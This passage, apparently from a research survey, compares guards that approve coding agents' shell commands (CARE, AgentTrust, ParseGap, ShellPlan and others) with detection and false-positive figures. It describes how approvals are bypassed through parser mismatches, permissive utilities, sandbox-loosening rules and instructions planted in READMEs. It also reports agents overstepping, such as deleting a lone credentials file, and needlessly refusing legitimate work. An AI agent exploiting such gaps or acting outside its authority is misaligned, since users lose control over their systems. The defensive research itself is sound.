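Rice's theorem is a mathematical result, so it will apply to future guards too. No monitor of a single run can enforce an exact ban on leaks either. But both results rule out only perfect enforcement. If users accept that some harmless work will be blocked, they can still have a guard that never allows certain kinds of harm, provided it can examine everything that matters to the decision.

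That condition is the hard one for a command guard because the guard reads only the command, before execution. It cannot tell Monday's `npm test` from Tuesday's, or intervene once the tests have started. Developers can have the guard read project files, or add limits in the operating system. These measures slow the check, add prompts or restrict the program, but improving the guard's rules alone cannot provide the same protection. For everyday coding work, this limit probably matters more than Rice's theorem.

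Developers could fix other failures with more engineering. They can make the guard and the shell interpret a command line in the same way, and test how often the two differ. They can also run the exact copy of a script that the guard checked, and keep the guard's settings where the agent cannot write. Separating a stranger's authority from the user's takes more work, because the program has to track where each request came from, and today's agents mostly run with a single set of rights throughout a session.

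## Tests of guards on labelled commands and agent tasks

Researchers usually measure how often a guard makes mistakes by giving it commands already labelled dangerous or safe. The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands the guard blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe commands it blocks. Other tests give an agent whole tasks and compare its behaviour with and without the guard.

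### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a command guard of the same name that handles most commands with fixed rules and uses a language model only for doubtful ones. The guard receives the command and a few facts about the machine, such as the location of the project folder, but not the user's request or the conversation.

CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, for example by removing wrappers and decoding encoded text, without running any of it. It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1.

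| Score | What it measures | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The kind of action the program performs | 0 for reading files, 0.40 for network transfers, 0.75 for changing permissions |
| Path | The most sensitive file the command touches, and whether it reads or writes it | 0 inside the project, 0.10 for reading a system file, 0.70 for writing one, 0.85 for reading cloud credentials |
| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 known risky patterns | The rule's confidence, multiplied by 1.00 if it comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, or 0.60 if the team wrote it |
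| Structure | The riskiest piece of shell syntax | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 0.30 for a command substitution, 1.00 for a pipe into an interpreter |

CARE adds these together with fixed weights:

```
score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

It allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. The `grep` command from earlier, which saves its results inside the project, would score 0 and run at once. One of Liu and colleagues' examples, an `rsync` command that copies a finished build to another machine, scores 0.40 for meaning and 0.75 for pattern. Its total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the 0.35 threshold for denial.

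Commands in the middle band need a further decision. None of the three main scores can add more than 0.3, so a command whose only suspicious act was reading a file of cloud credentials would get just 0.255. CARE therefore has extra rules that deny a middle-band command if it touches a secret, writes to a protected location or strongly matches a catalogued attack. CARE sends the rest to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with their scores and an instruction to deny when in doubt. The model allowed the `rsync` command. CARE can also run without the model and block every middle-band command.

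### Results on 549 commands

The main test has 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands come from Atomic Red Team, a library that security teams use to imitate attackers. Nearly all the safe ones come from NL2Bash, a collection of ordinary shell commands paired with English descriptions.

| Guard | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
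| List of 22 patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Model judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without the model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE caught 167 dangerous commands, missed 53 and blocked three safe ones. Not all of the guards it was compared with were strong. Granite Guardian is IBM's classifier for unsafe text and was not designed for shell commands. The model judge is the same Qwen model that CARE uses, prompted to give a one-word verdict on each command, and a more capable model might have done much better.

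CARE's fixed rules decided all but 23 of the 549 commands. Of the 117 commands that fell in the middle band, the extra rules denied 94 and the model reviewed the rest. It confirmed the denial of 20 and allowed three, all of them harmless copies between machines. That cut the false positives from six to three, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also accounts for the slowest decisions. Half of all commands took less than a quarter of a millisecond, but the slowest one per cent took about 50 milliseconds or more.

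Liu and colleagues switched off one score at a time in the version without the model to find out which scores matter most. Detection fell from 75.91 per cent to 42.27 without the meaning score, 52.73 without the path score, 60.91 without the pattern score and 73.18 without the structure score. If the weights and thresholds stayed the same, removing any score also lowered every total, so retuning the thresholds might have recovered some of the lost detection.

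Changing the lower threshold had an even larger effect. Moving it from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.82 per cent but also raised false positives to 23.10 per cent. The likely cause is programs missing from CARE's list of about 250. An unlisted program gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total. Like a denylist, CARE therefore lets an unlisted program run at the default threshold unless something else about the command looks risky.

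Detection also varies widely between kinds of danger.

| Kind of danger | Commands | Pattern list | Model judge | Granite Guardian | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 26 | 50.0% | 84.6% | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| Escape from the workspace | 80 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Credentials | 38 | 34.2% | 65.8% | 86.8% | 92.1% |
| Download and run | 5 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Persistence | 24 | 4.2% | 95.8% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
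| Permissions | 34 | 17.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 70.6% |
| Resource abuse | 13 | 15.4% | 92.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Commands that escape the workspace account for 30 of CARE's 53 misses. The model judge did better on persistence, catching 23 of the 24 commands, while CARE caught 18. The test contains only five commands that download code and run it, which is one of the best-known routes to remote code execution. CARE caught four of them (80 per cent), but five commands are far too few to estimate how well any of these guards stops such attacks. The labels for the kinds of danger are also approximate.

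### False alarms when danger is rare

Forty per cent of the commands in this test are dangerous. The share would be far lower for an agent doing ordinary work, which changes what the rates mean for a user. Suppose 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous and each guard performs as it did in the test.

| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Missed | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 patterns | 2 | 8 | 0 |
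| Model judge | 7 | 3 | about 1,120 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 | 2 | about 4,590 |
| CARE | 8 | 2 | about 91 |

If 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE catches about 8 of them (10 × 0.7591) and wrongly blocks about 91 safe commands (9,990 × 0.0091). The share of blocks that are justified is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. In this example it is about 7.7 per cent, or one block in 13. Liu and colleagues work a similar example with 1 per cent of commands dangerous, in which CARE catches about 76, misses 24 and wrongly blocks about 90, so almost half the blocks are justified. The number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all commands are safe in both examples.

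When danger is rare, a small difference in the false-positive rate matters more to the user than a large difference in detection. CARE's false-positive rate is based on three mistakes in 329 commands, so the true rate for commands of that kind could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 2.6 per cent, or roughly 30 to 260 false alarms in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues also measured how false alarms affected an agent's success on 300 harmless shell tasks. The agent solved 57.33 per cent of them without a guard and 57.00 per cent with CARE, which blocked one command. With Granite Guardian, which blocked 131 commands, it solved only 36.67 per cent. Giving the agent up to five turns per task did not fix the problem, because the agent kept proposing commands and Granite Guardian blocked 529 in all.

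### Whether the rates carry over

The base-rate calculation assumes that the test rates hold in real use. CARE's results on other commands cast doubt on that. Liu and colleagues tested CARE on three more sets of dangerous commands: misuses of ordinary programs from the GTFOBins catalogue, disguised commands, and snippets from Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits. They paired each set with an equal number of safe commands that the main test had not used. Some of these safe commands, such as those that delete temporary files, contained words that look dangerous.

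CARE's false-positive rate was 13.04, 11.60 and 8.13 per cent on the three sets. At those rates, 10,000 mostly safe commands would produce about 800 to 1,300 false alarms instead of 91. CARE still caught roughly nine in ten of the disguised commands, but the published scores imply that it caught only 41 of the 69 GTFOBins commands and 66 of the 123 from Exploit-DB. The list of 22 patterns appears to have caught 86 of the Exploit-DB commands, because published exploits reuse a few standard destructive commands.

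The main test may have suited CARE unusually well. Of CARE's 139 pattern rules, 92 come from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and Atomic Red Team labels each of its commands with a technique from that catalogue. Liu and colleagues kept variants of the same command from appearing in both the tuning set and the test, but they acknowledge that the sources may still overlap.

In a harder test, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to malicious requests, and Liu and colleagues ran them in a container. They counted "realised harm" whenever the guard allowed a command and it ran successfully. This happened for 74.83 per cent of the commands with no guard, 37.33 per cent with CARE's fixed rules alone, and 52.50 per cent when CARE also used its model. The model had corrected three mistakes in the main test, but here adding it led to 91 more cases of realised harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that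 this is because the same model wrote and judged the commands. They recommend CARE without the model to anyone who puts stopping harm first.

Results differ even more when different teams test the same product. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17 per cent of real overreach and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless calls. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich found that auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of safe ones. They used 128 scenarios about tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Opus labelled the 253 resulting actions, and people checked some of the labels.

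The figures can differ without either being simply wrong, because the outside test concentrated on requests whose limits were unclear, while most of Anthropic's harmless calls were probably routine. The 81 per cent also covers auto mode as a whole, which lets most edits inside the project through without consulting the classifier, so some of the misses may be edits the classifier never checked. A user who mostly makes vague requests to clean up servers should still expect results closer to the second pair of figures.

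### AgentTrust and its author's labels

CARE handles only shell commands. AgentTrust (Yang, 2026) also checks file operations, web requests and database queries. It undoes common ways of disguising an action, compares the action with 170 rules, and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". An optional part tracks earlier actions in the session, and another sends unclear cases to a language model.

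Yang wrote 300 test scenarios, 50 in each of six categories, and labelled them using a written rubric. An action gets a higher risk level if it is irreversible, reaches beyond the project, or involves credentials. Yang counts a false positive when the guard does anything other than allow a safe action, and a miss when it allows a dangerous action or only warns about it.

| Guard | Verdicts that match the label | False positives | Misses |
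|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 patterns | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

With the rules alone, AgentTrust missed seven of 129 dangerous actions. Adding DeepSeek-V3 cut that to one but raised the false positives from three to 12 out of 133 safe actions, so overall accuracy fell. The model tended to flag routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about which servers mattered. As a judge on its own, DeepSeek-V3 missed far fewer dangerous actions than CARE's Qwen judge did in Liu and colleagues' test, but the two tests used different commands.

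The 95 per cent match is less impressive than it looks because Yang wrote both the rules and the labels, and used these scenarios while developing the rules. An early version with 22 rules matched 44.3 per cent of the labels, and the next, with 68 rules, matched 94.0 per cent. Much of that rise probably came from writing rules to fit the scenarios. No one else's labels are available to show how often other people would agree with Yang's.

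To reduce this problem, Yang built a second set of 630 scenarios after freezing the rules. But when one of them exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. AgentTrust missed 6.4 per cent of the dangerous actions in this set, and Yang says that this does not measure performance on new commands. The set does show that the step that undoes disguises helps with disguised commands of the kinds Yang anticipated, because the miss rate rose to 15.7 per cent without it.

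### Written guidance in whole tasks

A test on whole tasks can measure whether the agent still finishes its work. Dai and Wang (2026) ran such a test in *AGENTGUARD* on a guardrail made entirely of instructions. They started with 642 recorded failures of coding agents on 382 tasks, and derived 15 rules from the 461 failures on 282 of those tasks. Under one rule, the agent must not weaken a failing test when the user asked for a fix to the program, unless the task explicitly calls for correcting the test. Before acting, the agent loads only the rules relevant to its current step. Because the rules only add text to the model's prompt, they cannot block any action.

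Dai and Wang then ran 100 of the remaining tasks three times each with the rules and three times each without, for 600 runs in all. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, working on one Python project. Each task mixed legitimate steps with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
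| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The improvement is large, but "abnormal" also covers behaviour other than insecure interaction, such as edits to unrelated files and reports that the evidence does not support, so the table doesn't show how many dangerous commands the rules prevented. Every task also came from a collection of recorded failures and had a planted problem, so 69 per cent is a poor estimate for ordinary work. Three reviewers judged every run and agreed closely, but they could tell which runs had the rules and may have judged those runs more leniently.

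The baseline is also weak because the agent without the rules received no extra guidance. Kozak and colleagues found that a short security reminder corrected about 65 per cent of the insecure steps they replayed, so some of the gain might come from any reminder to be careful rather than from the learned rules. A third group of runs with a generic reminder could have separated the two effects.

With the rules, the agent often recognised the planted problem and then abandoned safe work that it could still have done. Tests on single commands cannot detect this drawback of refusals. Reviewers found that the rules prevented an abnormal action in 129 of the 300 guarded runs, but in 29 of those the agent also left legitimate work unfinished.

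### An approval layer without approvers

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested an approval layer for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. The layer has an allowlist, a check of each command's apparent purpose, a set of risk patterns, and a guard for high-risk tools outside a sandbox. It allows low-risk operations, denies critical ones and, under the strict policy used in the test, holds the rest for a person to approve.

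The team ran 47 attack scenarios with six models, first without the layer and then with it.

| Model | Scenarios stopped without the layer | Extra stops with the layer | Combined defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 | 8 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 1 | 19.1% |

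The main result is an overall defence rate of 19 to 92 per cent, but most of that defence comes from the models' own refusals. Without the layer, 156 scenario runs across the six models got past the agent. The layer stopped 18 of them, about 12 per cent.

Even that figure may be too high for real use. Shan and colleagues leave tests with human operators to future work, so their count appears to treat commands held for approval as stopped. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands. If all eight extra stops with GPT 5.3 Codex had depended on approvers like those, about one of the eight commands would have been stopped.

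All 47 scenarios are attacks, so the study provides no false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the shell part of this layer to compare it with CARE, and their results are a partial substitute. Their version caught 57.27 per cent of the dangerous commands in their main test and blocked one of the 329 safe ones. The layer did much worse on Shan and colleagues' attacks, many of which are dangerous only because of a file or an earlier step. The models also refused some of the more obvious attacks before the layer could act.

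### What a label leaves out

Liu and colleagues label the command `pip install -r requirements.txt` as safe. As with `npm ci`, its safety depends on the packages listed in another file, but the label is fixed, so a guard that always allows this command is always marked correct on it. Such tests don't include cases where the packages are malicious, so their detection rates don't measure a large part of the risk of remote code execution.

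Shan and colleagues' scenarios include a few dangers of this type. In one, a configuration file changes the meaning of a familiar Git command. In another, a file inside the sandbox is a link to a sensitive file outside it. A pattern matched only against the command text can't detect either danger. CARE follows such links before it scores a path, so a guard can recover some of the information missing from the command if its developers know which files to check.

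A command's label also doesn't record what the user wanted. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks for a folder of five files to be tidied. One agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest. Another also deletes `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the live system's credentials. *Overeager Coding Agents* treats this as a question of authorisation, because deleting the file would have been fine if the user had asked for it. CARE could not tell whether the user had asked for the deletion, since it never receives the request. Yang's error analysis includes an upload command that is harmless or disastrous depending on which data the agent sends.

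Most labelled tests also judge each command alone. Liu and colleagues exclude harm that builds up over several commands, such as downloading a file in one step and executing it in a later one. AgentTrust has a component for this problem, with seven patterns of actions that are dangerous in combination. When Yang switched it off, accuracy did not change, because the test cleared the session before each scenario and the component never had a sequence to examine. The component took about 1.6 of the guard's 1.8 milliseconds per action. Its benefit remains unmeasured, and Yang plans a test made of multi-step attacks.

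Richer tests would have to give the guard more information. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the approver is a language model that receives the user's task, the earlier steps, the command and a report of what the command did when it ran. The command's changes become permanent only if the approver allows them. The approver must also consider code that the command has set up to run at a later build or startup. It is told not to treat a report with no sign of network activity or access to credentials as proof that the command is safe, because one run may not trigger everything the code can do.

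## Tests that compare approval with execution

ParseGap, a testing system that Li described in a November 2026 preprint, compares a coding agent's approval decisions with what the commands do when run, rather than with labels recording someone's advance judgement. It submits each command to the agent's own checker, the part of the product that decides whether a command may run, and separately runs the same command in Bash. If the checker allows a command whose observed effects break the policy, ParseGap records a violation.

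This is a form of differential testing, in which engineers give two programs the same input and look for differences in how they handle it. Researchers have used it, for example, to compare programs that read the certificates behind HTTPS. Here the two programs are the checker and the shell. They should interpret a line of text the same way, but in all eight products that Li tested, each interprets the line separately.

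### How ParseGap detects a wrong approval

Li used the vendors' checkers unmodified. Bash ran in a Linux container with no network connection, and ParseGap restored the project folder before every run. ParseGap recorded which programs started and which files changed, both inside the project and in certain folders outside it.

The main policy was read-only. It allowed 18 programs for inspecting files, six read-only uses of Git, and limited uses of two other tools. Making any lasting change to a file or starting any program not on the list violated the policy.

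An input counted only if it broke this policy when Bash ran it without a guard. Of 4,546 candidates, 4,174 did. Without this filter, a malformed command that does nothing could count as a danger the guard caught or missed.

ParseGap measures unauthorised writes and program starts but not leaks, because Li left confidentiality out of scope. An approved command that only read a private key outside the project would not count as a violation.

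### Parsing, utilities and confinement

Approval and execution can diverge at three boundaries. One is parsing, where the checker and Bash split the command line differently. The checker may parse a line as one harmless command when Bash parses it as two, so the checker never applies its rules to the second.

At the utility boundary, the checker identifies the same commands as Bash, but one of the programs does more than the checker accounts for. Many small programs for viewing or sorting text can also save their output to a file or start a helper program. A checker that recognises only the program's name also approves those uses. Li's category also includes environment settings and redirections on the same line as the command.

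At the confinement boundary, approving a command loosens the sandbox, and the command then does something that the user's chosen settings would have prevented.

A single command can cross more than one boundary. Li separately counts some faults, such as an "allow" rule that overrides the product's own approval requirement, because they cross no boundary.

In Codex, an "allow" rule both approves a command and takes it out of the sandbox. Li treats this as a defect when the user has chosen a read-only sandbox. However, OpenAI documents the behaviour, and its *Running Codex safely* describes rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, so it is at least partly a design choice. Still, a user who selects read-only mode could reasonably expect it to apply to every command.

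### Results for eight products

Li found 17 root causes after merging inputs that exploited the same faulty decision. Seven were parsing faults, and five were gaps in the handling of utilities, environment settings or redirections. One was a fault in the order of rules, and two concerned confinement or a classifier for dangerous commands. The last two were permissive defaults for unattended runs, which Li does not count as defects.

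On 405 inputs that combined shell features into complicated syntax, five of the eight products wrongly allowed 4 per cent or less, and the other three allowed between 44 and 56 per cent. Careful parsing can evidently prevent most of these errors, though in one of the three weaker products, a later step overrode a correct detection.

Li built 55 inputs entirely from utilities that the policy allowed, and every product's checker wrongly approved some of them. Continue approved 9, Mistral Vibe 20, and the other six between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe's 15 hand-written checks for individual programs probably helped, but it still approved more than a third of the inputs.

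The two strictest products also interrupted more harmless work than most. Continue escalated 11 per cent of the 161 harmless read-only commands and Mistral Vibe 17 per cent, while five of the other six products escalated less than 4 per cent. Codex escalated 23 per cent and still approved 39 of the 55 utility inputs, so frequent interruptions do not guarantee good protection.

Li then ran the complete products with two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked the models directly to carry out the test commands. Prohibited effects occurred in all 16 combinations of product and model. The user's rules should have prevented these effects in 14 combinations, and the other two involved Continue's permissive default for unattended runs. All 56 control trials went as expected, which confirms that the guards were on.

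Because the models received direct requests, these trials show that the effects can occur, but not how often they would in ordinary use. In a smaller test, Li put the request in a project's README instead, and two products caused the effect in 12 of 18 trials.

### Disclosure and fixes

On 22 November 2026, Li reported the new defects privately to the vendors and to the maintainers of a shared parsing library. The usual 90-day disclosure window runs until 20 February 2027. The preprint withholds the exact inputs that trigger unpatched defects and records no fixes for them. Roo Code and Continue are unlikely to get fixes because their maintainers had already archived both projects.

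According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German article on advisories from October, Mistral fixed a flaw in Vibe's approval check in version 2.25.4, while an approval flaw in Roo Code will not be fixed. Li found gaps in Vibe's later version 3.1.4, so the earlier fix did not make the approval check reliable.

Li is the preprint's only author, and no other team appears to have repeated the tests. The tests cover only part of the market because Li excluded closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

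### How ShellPlan runs a command without a shell

Li's proposed remedy, an experimental guard called ShellPlan, interprets the command once, checks that interpretation and then carries it out itself. The search command from earlier shows the steps:

```
grep -rn "TODO" src > todo.txt
```

ShellPlan first compiles the line into a plan, a structured description of what should happen. Here the plan contains the program `grep`, its three arguments and a redirection to `todo.txt`. A plan can join several commands with `&&`, `||`, `;` or a pipe. It can also contain another plan, for command substitution. Each program's name must be written out in the line and cannot come from a variable.

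ShellPlan accepts only part of the Bash language and escalates any line that uses an unsupported feature, including `cd`, which changes the current folder. This makes it somewhat less convenient but avoids guesswork about what a complicated line means.

Next, ShellPlan compares each program's arguments with a specification. Li wrote specifications for 20 common utilities, counting Git as one. Each one lists the options the program may receive, which of those options take a value, and how many file names may follow. ShellPlan escalates everything else.

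The hand-written checks in Mistral Vibe instead form a denylist of known dangers, so they can miss dangers that aren't listed. An early prototype of ShellPlan without these specifications approved 32 of the 55 utility inputs, so interpreting the command line only once does not solve the problem by itself.

ShellPlan applies further checks to some programs. Git can start other programs according to a repository's settings, so ShellPlan reads those settings first and continues only if every one is on a list of safe settings. It escalates all interpreters, such as Python. It also refuses to run a program stored inside the project folder, where an attacker might have placed it.

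In read-only mode, ShellPlan allows output to be redirected only to `/dev/null`, a special file that discards everything written to it, so it would escalate the example, which redirects output to `todo.txt`. In the mode that allows writing, it would check that `todo.txt` is inside the project and is not one of Git's own files.

ShellPlan then fills in any variables and wildcards and checks the finished arguments again, because a variable's value may change what a program does. Finally, it starts `grep` directly through the operating system, using the same exec step that Bash uses. No shell receives the text, so no second interpretation can differ from the first.

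ShellPlan repeats its checks on the location of `todo.txt` when it opens the file. This guards against changes made between the first check and the file's use, at least for files that ShellPlan opens itself. Li tested this by having another process repeatedly swap a folder while ShellPlan tried to write to it. In 1,000 rounds, nothing was written outside the project, but 741 rounds ended in an unhandled error, which a product would need to recover from.

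Approval in ShellPlan never changes the sandbox settings, so it cannot create a divergence at the confinement boundary.

### The two theorems

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The single-interpretation theorem covers both possible verdicts:

- If ShellPlan cannot compile a command, or the policy rejects the plan, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of the files named in its redirections. It may run only a few fixed, read-only probes, such as the one that reads Git's settings.
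- If the policy accepts the plan, every process that ShellPlan creates directly is either one of the plan's commands, after passing all the checks, or a probe. No part of the original text goes to a shell.

The proof uses induction on how deeply plans are nested. A plan inside a command substitution is always smaller than the plan that contains it, so Li can prove the result for the smallest plans and extend it to larger ones.

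The theorem covers only the processes that ShellPlan creates. If a user's policy allows `npm test`, the theorem covers launching npm but not what npm then runs.

The effect-containment theorem goes further, but only for plans that consist entirely of utilities with a specification. Such a plan starts no programs except its own commands, the probes, and helpers specified in trusted settings. Apart from files those helpers write, the plan can write only to approved redirection targets, temporary files for sorting, and the index, a file Git uses to track the project.

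This result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker controls only the project's files and text that the agent reads, and that the environment variables ShellPlan inherits and all settings and programs outside the project are trustworthy. The second is that each utility behaves as its specification describes. It must interpret its options the same way ShellPlan does, and it must write files and start programs only in ways the theorem permits.

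The second assumption can be tested. Li tried 1,213 options, and for each one ShellPlan matched the utility on whether the option takes the next word as its value. In 765 runs with different Git settings, Git never started an unexpected program. These results apply to the versions in Li's container, so other versions would need the same tests.

Rice's theorem does not contradict either result, because ShellPlan may escalate harmless commands. But the guarantees leave out much of what a coding agent does. In the earlier example of a test that emptied a shop's orders table, the command was `npm test`, which has no specification. The address of the live database came from an inherited environment variable, which ShellPlan trusts. The theorems also do not restrict which private files a plan reads, only what it writes and starts.

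A proof about a model does not guarantee that the code matches the model. Li's audits found eight security flaws in one version of ShellPlan and six in the next. The audit of the final version found no flaws in read-only mode, but it found one arrangement of files that defeated part of the protection for Git's own data in the mode that allows writing.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

To measure both protection and interference with legitimate work, Li gave ten language models 19 tasks each. Nine tasks contained a hidden attack, six were ordinary development work, and four were harmless but designed to call for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Each model attempted every task without a guard and with each of three guards. Nobody was available to approve commands, so an escalated command failed and the agent had to find another way.

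| Guard | Successful attacks, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The times cover only the guard's own work, in tasks where the agent used the shell. The model judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ran on a remote server, which explains much of its six-second delay. A local model might respond much faster, as the judge in CARE's test did.

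ShellPlan stopped every attack, but it also left more harmless tasks unfinished than any other method. It stopped six more attacks than the model judge and left 13 more harmless tasks unfinished. The difference in security is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the attack success rate overlap. With 90 runs, ShellPlan's interval extends up to 4.1 per cent and the judge's extends down to 3.1 per cent.

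The choice of tasks exaggerates how much ShellPlan hinders harmless work, because 40 of the 100 harmless runs deliberately included requests for unsupported features. ShellPlan escalated the agent's initial command in all 40, but the agents still finished 25 of them by rewriting the command or using another tool. On ordinary development tasks, they completed 49 of 60 with ShellPlan and 53 of 60 without a guard.

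Most of the lost work came from weaker models.

| Models | Harmless tasks completed without a guard | With ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The frontier models completed all 36 of their ordinary tasks with ShellPlan. They could usually find an acceptable form of a refused command, while the smaller models often got stuck. A strict guard is therefore likely to cause fewer failed tasks as models improve. With a person present, many of the failed tasks would instead lead to approval prompts, but frequent prompts have their own drawbacks.

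In a separate test of 250 attack runs, ShellPlan again allowed no successful attacks, compared with 146 without a guard. It also approved none of ParseGap's 4,174 inputs. Li designed both ShellPlan and most of these attacks, and fixed flaws between versions, so these results are weaker evidence than if an independent team had chosen the inputs. ShellPlan also approved none of 207 working attacks that several language models produced.

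### Commands from recorded agent runs

The commands in benchmark tasks may not resemble those that agents normally write. Li therefore took 60 recorded agent runs, containing 1,457 shell commands, and replayed them in the original projects. Li fixed the test plan and its predictions in advance. Forty-eight of the runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub bug reports, and 12 came from the OpenHands agent working on a similar collection.

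In read-only mode, ShellPlan approved 343 of the 456 read-only steps in the SWE-bench runs (75 per cent), slightly more than Codex's checker did. It approved none of the 108 in the OpenHands runs, because every OpenHands command began by changing to the project folder with `cd`, which ShellPlan does not support. An OpenHands user would have seen a prompt for every command.

This failure looks fairly easy to repair. The `cd` command and a line-numbering program missing from the read-only policy account for 198 of the 221 escalated read-only steps. Li proposes tracking the current folder and adding a specification for the program, but the tested version does neither. Tracking the folder would also complicate the compiler, so its proofs would need to cover that change.

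Only 564 of the 1,457 recorded commands were read-only, since agents also edit files, run tests and start scripts. In read-only mode, ShellPlan approved 348 commands, or about 24 per cent of the total. It was right to escalate many of the others under that policy, but the policy permits little of an agent's normal work.

Li also tried a policy that added `pytest` and a program for comparing files, neither of which has a ShellPlan specification. ShellPlan approved 398 steps under this policy, and in 44 of them tests wrote files although the policy permitted no writing in the project. The 348 approved steps that used only utilities with specifications caused no prohibited effects, apart from updates to Git's index, which the theorem allows.

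Many of the 44 writes were probably harmless, since test runners often save caches, but a malicious test could have written files the same way. Under the same policy, the checkers of Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each approved 46 to 48 steps with prohibited effects, only slightly more than ShellPlan did. Once the user allows a test runner, starting it without a shell offers little extra protection.

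A separate experiment with Claude Code in *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) points to the same limit. Tying each approval to the exact tool call did not significantly reduce unapproved side effects of the programs that approved commands started.

### Whether ShellPlan gives the right output

A guard that replaces the shell also has to reproduce the shell's results. If it prints something different, the agent may draw a false conclusion and choose the wrong next step.

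On the SWE-bench commands, ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons. Li also tested 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, the collection that supplied most of CARE's safe commands. ShellPlan approved 434 of them, and 407 of those produced the same results as in Bash. Most of the other 27 either differed for harmless reasons, such as a limit on output length, or stopped with an explicit refusal.

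ShellPlan ran one command incorrectly. It gave a nested command no input where Bash would have passed it text from a pipe, so part of the output was missing and no warning appeared. This contradicted Li's prediction of perfect agreement. The command was harmless and met the conditions of both theorems, neither of which guarantees correct output.

### Using ShellPlan with an existing agent

Li also connected ShellPlan to Codex as an MCP server and switched off Codex's own shell tool. ShellPlan stopped all five attacks on read-only mode that had succeeded against Codex with "allow" rules. Across 23 traced runs, every program the server started matched an approved call or one of ShellPlan's probes.

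With ShellPlan connected this way, the commands ran outside Codex's sandbox and were confined instead by running as a separate user with few rights and a cleaned set of environment variables. A vendor that built ShellPlan into its product could presumably keep the original sandbox around the commands.

In the same tests, Codex itself triggered a program during startup, before the model had proposed any command. ShellPlan could not check that program, so the vendor has to fix this kind of flaw in the product.

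### A guard that judges actions

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes the remedy that Li considers closest to ShellPlan. Jing's guard examines a description of an action rather than shell text. The description includes the operation, the files involved, the protected area each file belongs to, and the identity of the program. An agent can submit this description directly, or a separate component can produce it from a shell command. If the command contains a pipe or command substitution, that component marks it as undecidable.

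Jing ran 65 short scripts, 57 of them harmful and eight harmless, first without the guard and then with it. Without the guard, 25 of the harmful scripts produced a prohibited effect that the monitors could observe. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. This was possible because the guard received the contents of each script. The command that starts a script contains little more than the file's name.

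That result depended on letting "ask" verdicts through. When Jing also blocked those, the guard stopped all eight harmless scripts, because it treated comments and other template text as actions it could not evaluate. Removing the template text before the check solved the problem in this test. Jing's guard cannot carry information from one statement to the next and does not cover effects outside the file system, such as sending data over a network.

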